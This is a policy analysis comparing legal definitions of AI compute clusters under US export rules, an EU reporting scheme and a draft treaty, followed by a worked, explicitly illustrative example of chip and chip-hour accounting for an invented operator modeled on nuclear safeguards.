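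The newest definition depends on who the customer is. Before November 2026, American export controls didn't stop a foreign data center from renting out chips to a company that couldn't legally buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chips.

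The rule requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

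| Definition | Location | Network | Size | Customer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | One data center | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Any | Revoked |
| 2024 proposed rule | Any | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10^20 operations per second | Any | Never in force |
| Draft treaty | Same place, or a network test | Over 25 Gbit/s, or work done together | Over 16 H100s | Any | No legal force |
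| EU reporting scheme | One data center | No test | At least 500 kW | Any | In force |
| July 2025 US order | One facility | No test | Over 100 MW of new AI load | Any | Issued to speed up permits |
| November 2026 US rule | One data center, or several linked ones | Linked, at any speed | Over 12 million TPP | Based in, or owned from, a listed country | In force, open to comment |

The Chip Security Act, the location-tracking bill in Congress, does not need to define a cluster, because a chip has a location whether or not it is part of a cluster.

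### Three cases

To compare the definitions, suppose each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision and needs 2.15 kW, roughly the average at Colossus 2. Its TPP is then about 40,000. Suppose also that the law in question applies at each site.

- **One campus:** 100,000 chips in four buildings of 25,000, joined by a fast network.
- **Two campuses:** 30,000 chips each, 700 miles apart, training one model together.
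- **Leased halls:** one operator rents 500 halls in different towns, with 200 chips in each.

| Definition | One campus | Two campuses | Leased halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Yes, if the campus is one data center | No | No |
| 2024 proposed rule | Yes | Yes, if the long link qualifies | Only if fast links join more than 200 halls |
| Draft treaty | Yes | Yes, as one cluster | Yes, every hall |
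| EU reporting scheme | Yes, each building | Yes, each campus | Only in data centers that reach 500 kW in total |
| July 2025 US order | Yes, if the campus is one facility | No | No |
| November 2026 US rule | If listed customers use over 300 chips | Same test, with the campuses combined if linked | Same test, but only if the halls are linked |

The draft treaty is the only one that covers all three cases without conditions, largely because its threshold is so low. Sixteen H100s would need about 50 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. Measured by TPP, two of NVIDIA's Rubin chips exceed the limit, so a tray of four would be a covered cluster. That suits a treaty meant to stop nearly all frontier development, but under a more permissive agreement, the verifier would have to deal with a huge number of small owners who pose little risk.

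The EU scheme covers many of the same sites but provides much weaker evidence about AI, because it includes data centers with no AI chips and its energy figures cannot replace a chip count.

### How "single data center" changes the answer

Each building on the example campus has a capacity of about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the threshold in the 2023 order, but the whole campus has 2.5 × 10^20, which is above it. The operator therefore has to report all 100,000 chips if "data center" means a campus, and nothing if it means a building.

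This question would have come up at real sites, since Meta's 129,000-GPU cluster filled five buildings. The word "facility" causes the same problem in the July 2025 order, since each building in the example needs about 54 MW but the whole campus needs 215 MW. The order's phrase "new load" can also exclude a large site that grows in stages, because an extra 60 MW wouldn't qualify even at a campus that already uses 200 MW.

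The simplest fix is to define "data center". A drafter could treat buildings as one data center if they share an operator and are on the same or adjoining land, or if a private network joins them. Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb would work as a fallback, though any fixed distance will produce odd results for sites just beyond it.

### How the words about networks change the answer

In 2024, BIS dropped "single data center" from its definition, which solves the problem for one campus and makes it possible to treat two distant campuses as one cluster. Without that phrase, the definition depends entirely on the network. It covers machines that are "transitively connected", so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

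It isn't clear whether a 700-mile line meets this test. The proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", and an operator could argue that this doesn't cover a line between two data centers. BIS left out the words "data center" when it described the same threshold in its request for comments, so either side could quote the document.

The 300 Gbit/s threshold is also a problem, because two sites can train a trillion-parameter model with average traffic of anywhere from 8 to 800 Gbit/s, depending on the method. Two pairs of campuses could do equal amounts of training, and the definition might cover only the pair with the faster connection. A speed threshold is more reliable inside a building, where efficient training needs fast links between nearly all the chips.

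The November 2026 rule instead depends on what the network is for. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as linked if their network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data" as if they were one site. The word "and" suggests that the network must do all three. The two campuses in the example share a job, but they may not balance workloads if each has a fixed part of the training, so they might not count as linked. The draft treaty avoids this problem by connecting its tests with "or", so chips that fail the location and speed tests still count together if they work together.

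A test based on joint work suits a training limit better than one based on link speed, but it is harder to check from outside. A verifier can measure a cable's capacity during a visit but needs records to know what the cable carried. An agreement can use both tests. A fast link would create a presumption that the sites are one cluster, and a declared joint run would make them one cluster at any link speed.

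### Adding up one operator's holdings

None of the six definitions adds together everything one operator has. The operator with 500 leased halls runs as many chips as the campus, yet most of the definitions don't cover it, because they count each hall separately unless a network connects it to others. The operator may have chosen small halls for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of power, but a verifier would still need to know about the 100,000 chips.

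Export law has already used a rule of this kind for shipments. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), suppliers could send small quantities of chips to most countries without a license, up to a yearly maximum of 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, for each recipient. Ten orders of 500 chips to one recipient in a year therefore counted as 5,000 chips, whoever sold them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule's exceptions.

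A yearly total for each recipient works only if the law defines when related recipients count as one. Suppose the 500 halls belong to 25 subsidiaries with 4,000 chips each, and a law covers anyone with more than 10,000 chips. None of the subsidiaries exceeds the threshold, although their parent company has 100,000 chips in total.

US chip controls have depended partly on a company's parent since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS restated in May 2026 that this applies even to subsidiaries outside the restricted countries. The agency had said a year earlier that it wouldn't enforce the January 2025 rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts of earlier guidance still applied. A treaty should therefore put its test for common control in a separate article, so that the test clearly still applies if a limit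 is suspended.

"Ultimate parent" is a narrow test, because a joint venture may have two large shareholders and no single parent. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring suppliers to check customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" from the listed countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An agreement could count a joint venture's chips in full for every company that can direct their use, and subtract the duplicates when calculating a national total.

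The company that owns the chips often isn't the one that uses them. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns chips that OpenAI uses. A rule that added up chips by owner would combine Oracle's sites for many unrelated customers and miss what OpenAI rents from other providers. The agreement needs a total for each operator and another for each long-term customer. Providers can take the customer totals from their billing records.

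The customer total also matters for the November 2026 rule. A Chinese company that rented 200 chips in each of 50 unconnected data centers would have 10,000 chips, or about 400 million TPP, without passing the threshold at any of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that providers with linked sites consider whether to put the computing that serves customers from the listed countries in a separate pool. If they do, that pool would be a natural accounting unit, with its own chip count and chip-hours.

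Holdings change over time, so the law also has to state when they are measured. The 2024 proposal handled this well. It would have required companies to notify BIS every quarter and to include any cluster they planned to acquire in the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. This delay stops accounts from opening and closing whenever a holding moves slightly above or below a threshold.

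The November 2026 rule can also apply if a data center starts serving listed customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived, even though no hardware has moved. Data centers that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

### How thresholds age

A capacity threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so roughly 100,000 of them were needed to reach the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. At 4-bit precision, 40 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, or about 2,900 chips, reach 10^20. Those racks need about 9 MW, which a medium-sized cloud company could easily have.

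Part of that drop occurs because the 2024 proposal doesn't name a number format. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold. The proposal does settle two other points, either of which could have changed the count by a factor of two. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excludes "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros.

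TPP corrects for this because it multiplies speed by the number of bits, so doubling the speed by halving the bits leaves the score unchanged. Each chip's TPP still rises as chips improve, so a fixed threshold allows fewer of the newer ones. The 12 million TPP threshold allows 750 H100s, 300 of the chips in the example or about 85 Rubin chips. One full Vera Rubin rack is just below the threshold, and a customer who rents two racks is well above it.

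Power thresholds, by contrast, exempt more computing as hardware becomes more efficient. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, a hall that stays just under 500 kW will be able to do about ten times as much computing after five years and still fall outside the EU scheme.

Better algorithms loosen both kinds of threshold because they get more capability from the same compute. As hardware improves, a fixed capacity threshold covers more and more ordinary equipment, but it may still miss a small cluster that better algorithms have made dangerous.

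### Fixed or adjustable thresholds

One argument for a fixed threshold is that a campus takes years to plan and build, and the company needs to know at the start whether inspectors will have a right to enter. A fixed threshold also keeps the accounts comparable over time. If the threshold falls from 10,000 chips to 5,000, the national total rises because more operators are counted, and a reader could mistake this for new construction.

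Rival states have a further reason to want a threshold that nobody can change alone. If a technical committee can halve it, each side will worry about who controls the committee. A simple fixed limit can be useful even if it is crude, because both sides know exactly what they agreed to.

The argument against fixing the number in the text is that it will soon be wrong. Biden's order let the Commerce Department modify its thresholds, and less than a year later BIS proposed tripling the network speed and dropping the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center. The higher speed would have exempted clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, while dropping the single-site requirement would have covered clusters spread over several sites. If the department couldn't modify the thresholds, the US would have needed a new order for each correction. Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three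 or six months, which would keep a threshold current but is too frequent for rules that decide where companies build.

BIS has tried two compromises. The first was a schedule announced in advance. In its answers to questions about the January 2025 rule, BIS said a three-year roadmap would give industry predictability, but it left the amounts for later years open because security needs and the industry were changing. The schedule's predictability also depended on political support. Four months later, the next administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

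The other compromise ties the limit to the market. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required exporters of H200 chips to China to show that the total TPP of these exports would not exceed half of what they had shipped to American customers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. If American shipments double, the limit doubles without an amendment to the rule. This limits exports to China relative to American shipments, but it sets no absolute cap, so both totals can keep growing. It also depends on sales figures that the other side would need to be able to verify.

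It seems best for a treaty to fix the tests in its main text and put the numbers in an annex that the parties can revise once a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention could serve as a model. If its executive council recommends a technical change to an annex, the change takes effect unless a member state objects within 90 days. An objection sends the change to the full conference of members. An AI agreement would also need a default for years when the parties can't agree. Keeping the old number would favor whichever side gains from delay, so the annex could instead lower the threshold by a small fixed percentage.

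Existing operators should get perhaps six months' notice before a lower threshold applies. When it takes effect, the accounts should record chips added by the rule change on a separate line from chips added by purchase.

### Wording that covers all three cases

Most of the existing definitions decide only who has to report. They don't set a boundary where someone can count what is inside and see what crosses, as paragraph 110 of INFCIRC/153 does for nuclear material. An agreement needs both, and it can state them separately:

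- **Coverage.** The agreement applies to an operator if it and all companies under common control run AI chips with a combined capacity above the figure in the annex, at any number of sites.
- **Accounting unit.** Each building that holds those chips is one unit. A leased hall in a building with other operators is a unit of its own.
- **Linked units.** Units are linked for any period in which they train the same model, at any distance and at any network speed. The operator reports one total for the run as well as the account for each unit.
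- **Customers.** An operator that rents out chips reports any customer whose combined use, with companies under common control, exceeds a second figure in the annex.
- **Measurement.** The annex states capacity in TPP and lists the value for each type of chip, so that operators and verifiers don't calculate it differently.

If the coverage threshold were 100 million TPP, or 2,500 of the example chips, the wording would cover all three operators. The campus would have four units, and the two distant sites would have one unit for each building, with a shared total for their training run. The operator of the leased halls would have 500 units, but it could ask the verifier to combine them into one account for inspection, just as a catch-all area combines small holders of nuclear material.

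A laboratory with a single server would stay below the threshold and be on the national list of small holders. The remaining weakness is that an operator might not disclose common control. The verifier would then have to find the connection in company registers, leases and payments, because counting chips wouldn't reveal it.

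## A worked set of accounts for one operator

Larkfield is an invented operator, and all its figures are illustrative. It runs 120,000 AI chips in three buildings on its North campus, 60,000 in one building on its South campus 700 miles away, and 5,000 in a hall it leases from another company. Under the wording suggested above, Larkfield has five accounting units: the four buildings and the leased hall.

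Larkfield's layout is partly based on a real site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of about 83,000 chips in five buildings with four data halls each. Larkfield's North buildings also have four halls each. Larkfield's racks hold 72 chips in 18 trays of four, like NVIDIA's NVL72.

### Building the accounts from the chip upwards

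Larkfield draws up its accounts in five steps.

1. It registers every chip by serial number and location.
2. It groups the chips by rack, and lists spare trays separately.
3. It adds up the racks in each hall and balances each building, comparing the expected number of chips with a physical count.
4. It adds the three North buildings together as a check, because a transfer between two of them shouldn't change the campus total.
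5. It opens a separate account for any training run that uses both campuses, and adds up the chip-hours from each.

| Accounting unit | Halls | Racks | Spare chips | Total chips on June 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 4 | 555 | 40 | 40,000 |
| North 2 | 4 | 555 | 40 | 40,000 |
| North 3 | 4 | 555 | 40 | 40,000 |
| South | 6 | 833 | 24 | 60,000 |
| Leased hall | 1 | 69 | 32 | 5,000 |
| Larkfield | 19 | 2,567 | 176 | 185,000 |

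The verifier receives the building balances and hall totals. Larkfield keeps the chip and rack records and sends only hashes of them, as in the tiered scheme described earlier. Nuclear accounting allows similar nesting. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* says that a state can subdivide the agreed material balance areas for its own purposes, as long as the agreed inventory measurement points stay the same.

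### Three borrowed forms and a new one

The IAEA's inventory change report, physical inventory listing and material balance report need few changes. None of them covers what the chips did, so Larkfield also files a use report.

| Report | Fields that carry over | New or changed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change | Entry number, date, type of change, sending and receiving units, batch, number of items, short note | Rack or tray number as the batch; chip type and capacity instead of weight; condition (installed, spare or faulty); hash of the serial numbers |
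| Physical inventory | Batch, number of items, location, date of count | Hall and rack position; empty slots |
| Material balance | Opening count, increases, decreases, shipper/receiver difference, book figure, closing count, difference | Chip-hours available, declared, idle and unexplained; no rounding adjustment, because chips are whole numbers |
| Use | None | Run or customer number, start and end, number of chips, chip-hours, matching entry at another site |

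In nuclear accounting, a batch is a quantity of material that accountants handle as one unit, even if it contains several separate items. A rack of 72 chips works well as the equivalent for AI compute. The form should still record the number of chips, because Meta's version of the previous NVIDIA generation spreads 72 chips over two racks.

Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA wants reports of changes in the structure of a batch, but not of ordinary movements inside an area. If an AI agreement copied this rule and treated each rack as a batch, replacing a tray could count as such a change. Larkfield would then have to report hundreds of repairs a month that took place entirely inside a building. The agreement should leave those changes to Larkfield's own rack records.

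### Five events in June

Twenty new racks arrive at North 3 on June 11. The IAEA requires a receiver of nuclear material to enter the shipper's figure first and report any difference separately. Larkfield follows the same rule for chips, so it enters 1,440 from the maker's packing list, then scans the racks and finds no difference. The chain-of-custody records that Scher and Thiergart discuss would give the verifier another company's evidence of the shipment.

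**A failed part.** On June 12, a chip fails in North 1. Repairs often start without a new part. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's technicians may first remove and reconnect a component, then swap it if the machine still fails its tests. Here, reconnecting doesn't help, so a technician replaces the whole tray with one from the store. The chip register gets eight entries and the rack record gets two, but the building's total doesn't change.

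On June 16, the operator returns the faulty tray to its maker and reports four chips leaving North 1. The replacement is still on its way at the end of the month. This delay is realistic, since *SAKURAONE* (2026), a report on a cluster used to develop language models, gives lead times of days to weeks for vendor parts.

The repaired machine also needs testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stresses the GPUs before a machine returns to service. A power meter would show the chips as busy during this test, although they are doing no work for users. Larkfield therefore records test time under maintenance.

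**Racks that change halls.** Hall 4 of North 3 has too little spare power for all the new racks. According to Ardestani and colleagues, moving installed AI racks is impractical at Meta because technicians would have to lay a lot of fiber again. Larkfield chooses six racks to move that it hasn't connected yet. On June 21, North 3 reports sending 432 chips to hall 2 of North 2, and North 2 reports receiving them.

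**A two-campus training run.** From June 5 to June 16, Larkfield trains one model on 21,600 chips in North 1 and 14,400 at South. It divides the work between campuses as Salpekar and colleagues divide it between buildings, keeping each complete copy of the model at one site, so each campus can report the hours of its own racks. The run account totals about 10.4 million chip-hours, or 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the 6.9 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 operations in the earlier examples, though neither campus reaches that threshold alone.

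**A block leased to a customer.** On June 16, a customer rents 25 racks in North 3 for the rest of the month. No hardware moves, so the inventory change report has no entry. The use report shows 648,000 chip-hours billed, of which the customer used 583,200.

These are the lines in the inventory change reports:

| Entry | Date | Filed by | Change | From | To | Batches | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
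| 1 | June 11 | North 3 | Receipt | Maker | North 3 | 20 racks | +1,440 |
| 2 | June 16 | North 1 | Shipment | North 1 | Maker | 1 tray | −4 |
| 3a | June 21 | North 3 | Shipment | North 3 | North 2 | 6 racks | −432 |
| 3b | June 21 | North 2 | Receipt | North 3 | North 2 | 6 racks | +432 |

These are the lines in the use reports:

| Entry | Dates | Filed by | Use | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
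| 4a | June 5–16 | North 1 | Run 7, matches 4b | 21,600 | 6,220,800 |
| 4b | June 5–16 | South | Run 7, matches 4a | 14,400 | 4,147,200 |
| 5 | June 16–30 | North 3 | Customer 12 | 1,800 | 648,000 |

The two sites also file matching hourly totals for the data they exchanged, which makes 288 lines at each end for the 12-day run. These accounts leave out the month's other repairs to keep the example short.

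### Closing the chip balance

Larkfield counts its chips at the end of June 30. Software lists the chips that have power, and staff scan the spare trays and unconnected racks by hand. Larkfield should copy the IAEA's practice of recording changes on the day of the count under the month then ending, here June, which avoids disputes about a rack that arrived that afternoon. It should also follow the IAEA in having the lists checked by people who did not write them.

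| Unit | Opening count | Increases | Decreases | Book figure | Closing count | Missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 40,000 | 0 | 4 | 39,996 | 39,996 | 0 |
| North 2 | 40,000 | 432 | 0 | 40,432 | 40,360 | 72 |
| North 3 | 40,000 | 1,440 | 432 | 41,008 | 41,080 | −72 |
| North campus | 120,000 | 1,440 | 4 | 121,436 | 121,436 | 0 |
| South | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
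| Leased hall | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Larkfield | 185,000 | 1,440 | 4 | 186,436 | 186,436 | 0 |

The accounts balance for the campus as a whole but not for two of its buildings. North 2 is 72 chips short, and North 3 has 72 too many. The difference is less than 0.2% of either building's stock, but chips can be counted individually, so the verifier asks Larkfield to explain it.

### Tracing 72 chips

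The hall totals narrow the search to two halls, because all the others match. Hall 4 of North 3 started with 138 racks, received 20 and sent away six, so it should have 152, but the count found 153. Hall 2 of North 2 should have 145 racks but has 144.

Larkfield then opens the rack records for those two halls. Five of the six racks on the transfer list are in North 2. The sixth is still in North 3, where a technician set it aside after finding a leaking coolant connector. The team that moved the racks confirmed the whole printed list instead of scanning each rack at the door, and North 2 accepted the same list.

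The two differences could still be unrelated, so the inspector checks the serial numbers in the North 3 rack against the register. All 72 match serial numbers that the register places in North 2. Camera footage from North 2's loading dock also shows only five racks arriving, which supports Larkfield's explanation without relying on the moving team's records.

This is an ordinary mistake. Wen and colleagues mention that actions are occasionally mis-recorded in Google's repair data, even though Google uses that data to run its own data centers. That makes an innocent cause plausible, but only the serial numbers and the camera confirm that the cause was innocent here.

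The inspector also wants to know if the rack did any undeclared work while it was in the wrong account. A meter on the electrical panel that serves that part of the hall shows no load from it. The inspector should avoid mixing types of meter, because Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies inside Meta's racks consistently gave higher readings than the panel meters. If the inspector added up the other racks' own readings and compared the sum with the panel's, the two figures would disagree even if nothing was wrong.

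Larkfield files two corrections, which reduce entries 3a and 3b from 432 chips to 360. IAEA rules in INFCIRC/153 require each correction to identify the entry it changes, so the original mistake stays visible. The accounts for both buildings now balance. If the rack had been in neither building, the campus account would have been 72 chips short as well, and Larkfield would have had to file a special report without delay if the possible loss exceeded an agreed limit.

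### Balancing the month's chip-hours

The misplaced rack hardly affects the time balance. It shifts 17,280 chip-hours between two buildings that have about 29 million each, so the verifier would never have noticed it there. After the corrections, the figures in millions of chip-hours are:

| Unit | Available | Joint run | Other declared work | Idle and maintenance | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
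| North 1 | 28.80 | 6.22 | 19.30 | 2.60 | 0.68 |
| North 2 | 28.89 | 0 | 25.40 | 2.80 | 0.69 |
| North 3 | 29.40 | 0 | 25.38 | 3.30 | 0.72 |
| South | 43.20 | 4.15 | 34.10 | 4.00 | 0.95 |
| Leased hall | 3.60 | 0 | 3.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Larkfield | 133.89 | 10.37 | 107.28 | 13.10 | 3.14 |

If each unit has the same percentage error as the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, its remainder is between 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors. None of these remainders would justify an alarm alone, but together they come to 2.6 standard errors if the errors are independent. A combined remainder that large would occur by chance in about one month in 200.

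All five remainders are also positive and about the same share of the available hours. This suggests a shared cause, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently Larkfield's chips work. If the errors are completely shared, the total remainder is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. The verifier can test this by repeating some of the declared work, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow.

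The verifier shouldn't let the question wait long, because three such months would be enough for a run of 10^25 operations.

Larkfield may also have to explain calculations that serve no model. Meta's engineers run dummy calculations during pauses in training to prevent sudden swings in power use, and these calculations can draw almost 800 watts per chip. A verifier who estimated work from power readings would infer computation that no declared job explains. The use report should mention such software, even though the training run's total already includes its hours.

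### How many entries each level needs

Repairs make up most of the inventory entries, so the burden depends on how often technicians replace a tray. At the fault rates estimated earlier, 185,000 chips would have 500 to 1,400 chip-related faults a month, but many faults don't need a new part. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year on 128 older GPUs. Eight required a replacement part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. In *SAKURAONE*, three of 21 events required replacement hardware from the vendor.

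At *DumpsterCluster*'s rate, Larkfield would replace about 120 GPUs a month, but that rate is based on one failure and is very uncertain. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. If those rates applied to trays and every failure required a new tray, Larkfield would replace about 900 to 2,300 of its 46,250 trays a month. The table below assumes 1,000 replacements a month, which is probably high.

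It also assumes one delivery of 20 racks and one transfer of five, as in June. Each unit sends faulty trays to the maker four times a month and receives replacements four times. At site level, the North buildings share these shipments. INFCIRC/153 already allows states to combine small amounts into one inventory change, so each shipment can be one line. The last column assumes one daily line of chip-hours for each unit.

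| Level | Number of units | Inventory entries a month | Daily use entries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 185,000 | about 18,000 | 5.6 million |
| Rack | 2,567 | about 2,000 | 77,000 |
| Hall | 19 | about 2,000 | 570 |
| Building or leased hall | 5 | 43 | 150 |
| Campus or leased site | 3 | 25 | 90 |

Each repair creates 16 entries in the chip register, eight for the swap and eight when the faulty tray leaves and its replacement arrives. It creates two at rack level. The hall total is no lower than the rack total because Larkfield keeps its spare trays outside the halls, so every repair sends one tray in and another out. The number of entries falls sharply at building level because those trips stay inside the building.

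At chip level, technicians would have to make about 600 scans a day across Larkfield's sites, and someone would have to check that they did. Some repairs will also take more than one swap, since a technician may replace one part, test the machine and then have to try another.

The verifier can get the detail of hall accounts without most of this burden. Larkfield reports only movements into or out of a building, along with the 19 hall totals at the end of each month. Those totals were enough to find the misplaced rack. If they don't balance, the verifier can ask for the movements in the affected halls.

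### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

Some problems in the accounts will come from the choice of unit rather than from mistakes or cheating. Four patterns should make the parties reconsider a boundary.

**Corrections keep happening in the same place.** Larkfield corrected two of its building-level entries in June after one unusual transfer, which is no cause for concern. If most later corrections also involved North 2 and North 3, the inspector should look at what those buildings share, such as a loading dock or storage yard. Corrections spread evenly over all five units would suggest poor training or bad software, and redrawing the boundaries wouldn't help.

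**Inspectors can't check enough of the transfers between halls.** A team with time to check 100 entries a month could check every building entry, but only 5% of the entries for transfers between halls. Larkfield could give each hall its own spare-parts store and still receive eight shipments a month. That would reduce the hall entries to about 155, but Larkfield would have to keep more spares. Unless it makes that change, the building is the better unit for reporting movements.

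**The accounts balance only after someone merges them.** This happened once with North 2 and North 3, for a reason that inspectors could confirm. If it happened every month, chips would probably be moving between the buildings by an unrecorded route. The verifier could merge the two accounts, but only after finding that route and bringing it inside the guarded area.

The same pattern can appear in the time balance. If North 1 had too many unexplained hours during joint runs and South had too few, Larkfield would probably be dividing the runs wrongly between the campuses. It should correct the entries in the run account instead of merging the campuses.

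**Short-lived units can disappear before anyone counts them.** Larkfield's joint run lasted 12 days and ended between two monthly counts. If its 500 racks had been a separate inventory unit, no monthly count would have included that unit. Customer leases and groups of racks that software rearranges every night have the same problem. They work well as entries in a use report, while the chips stay in a building's account.
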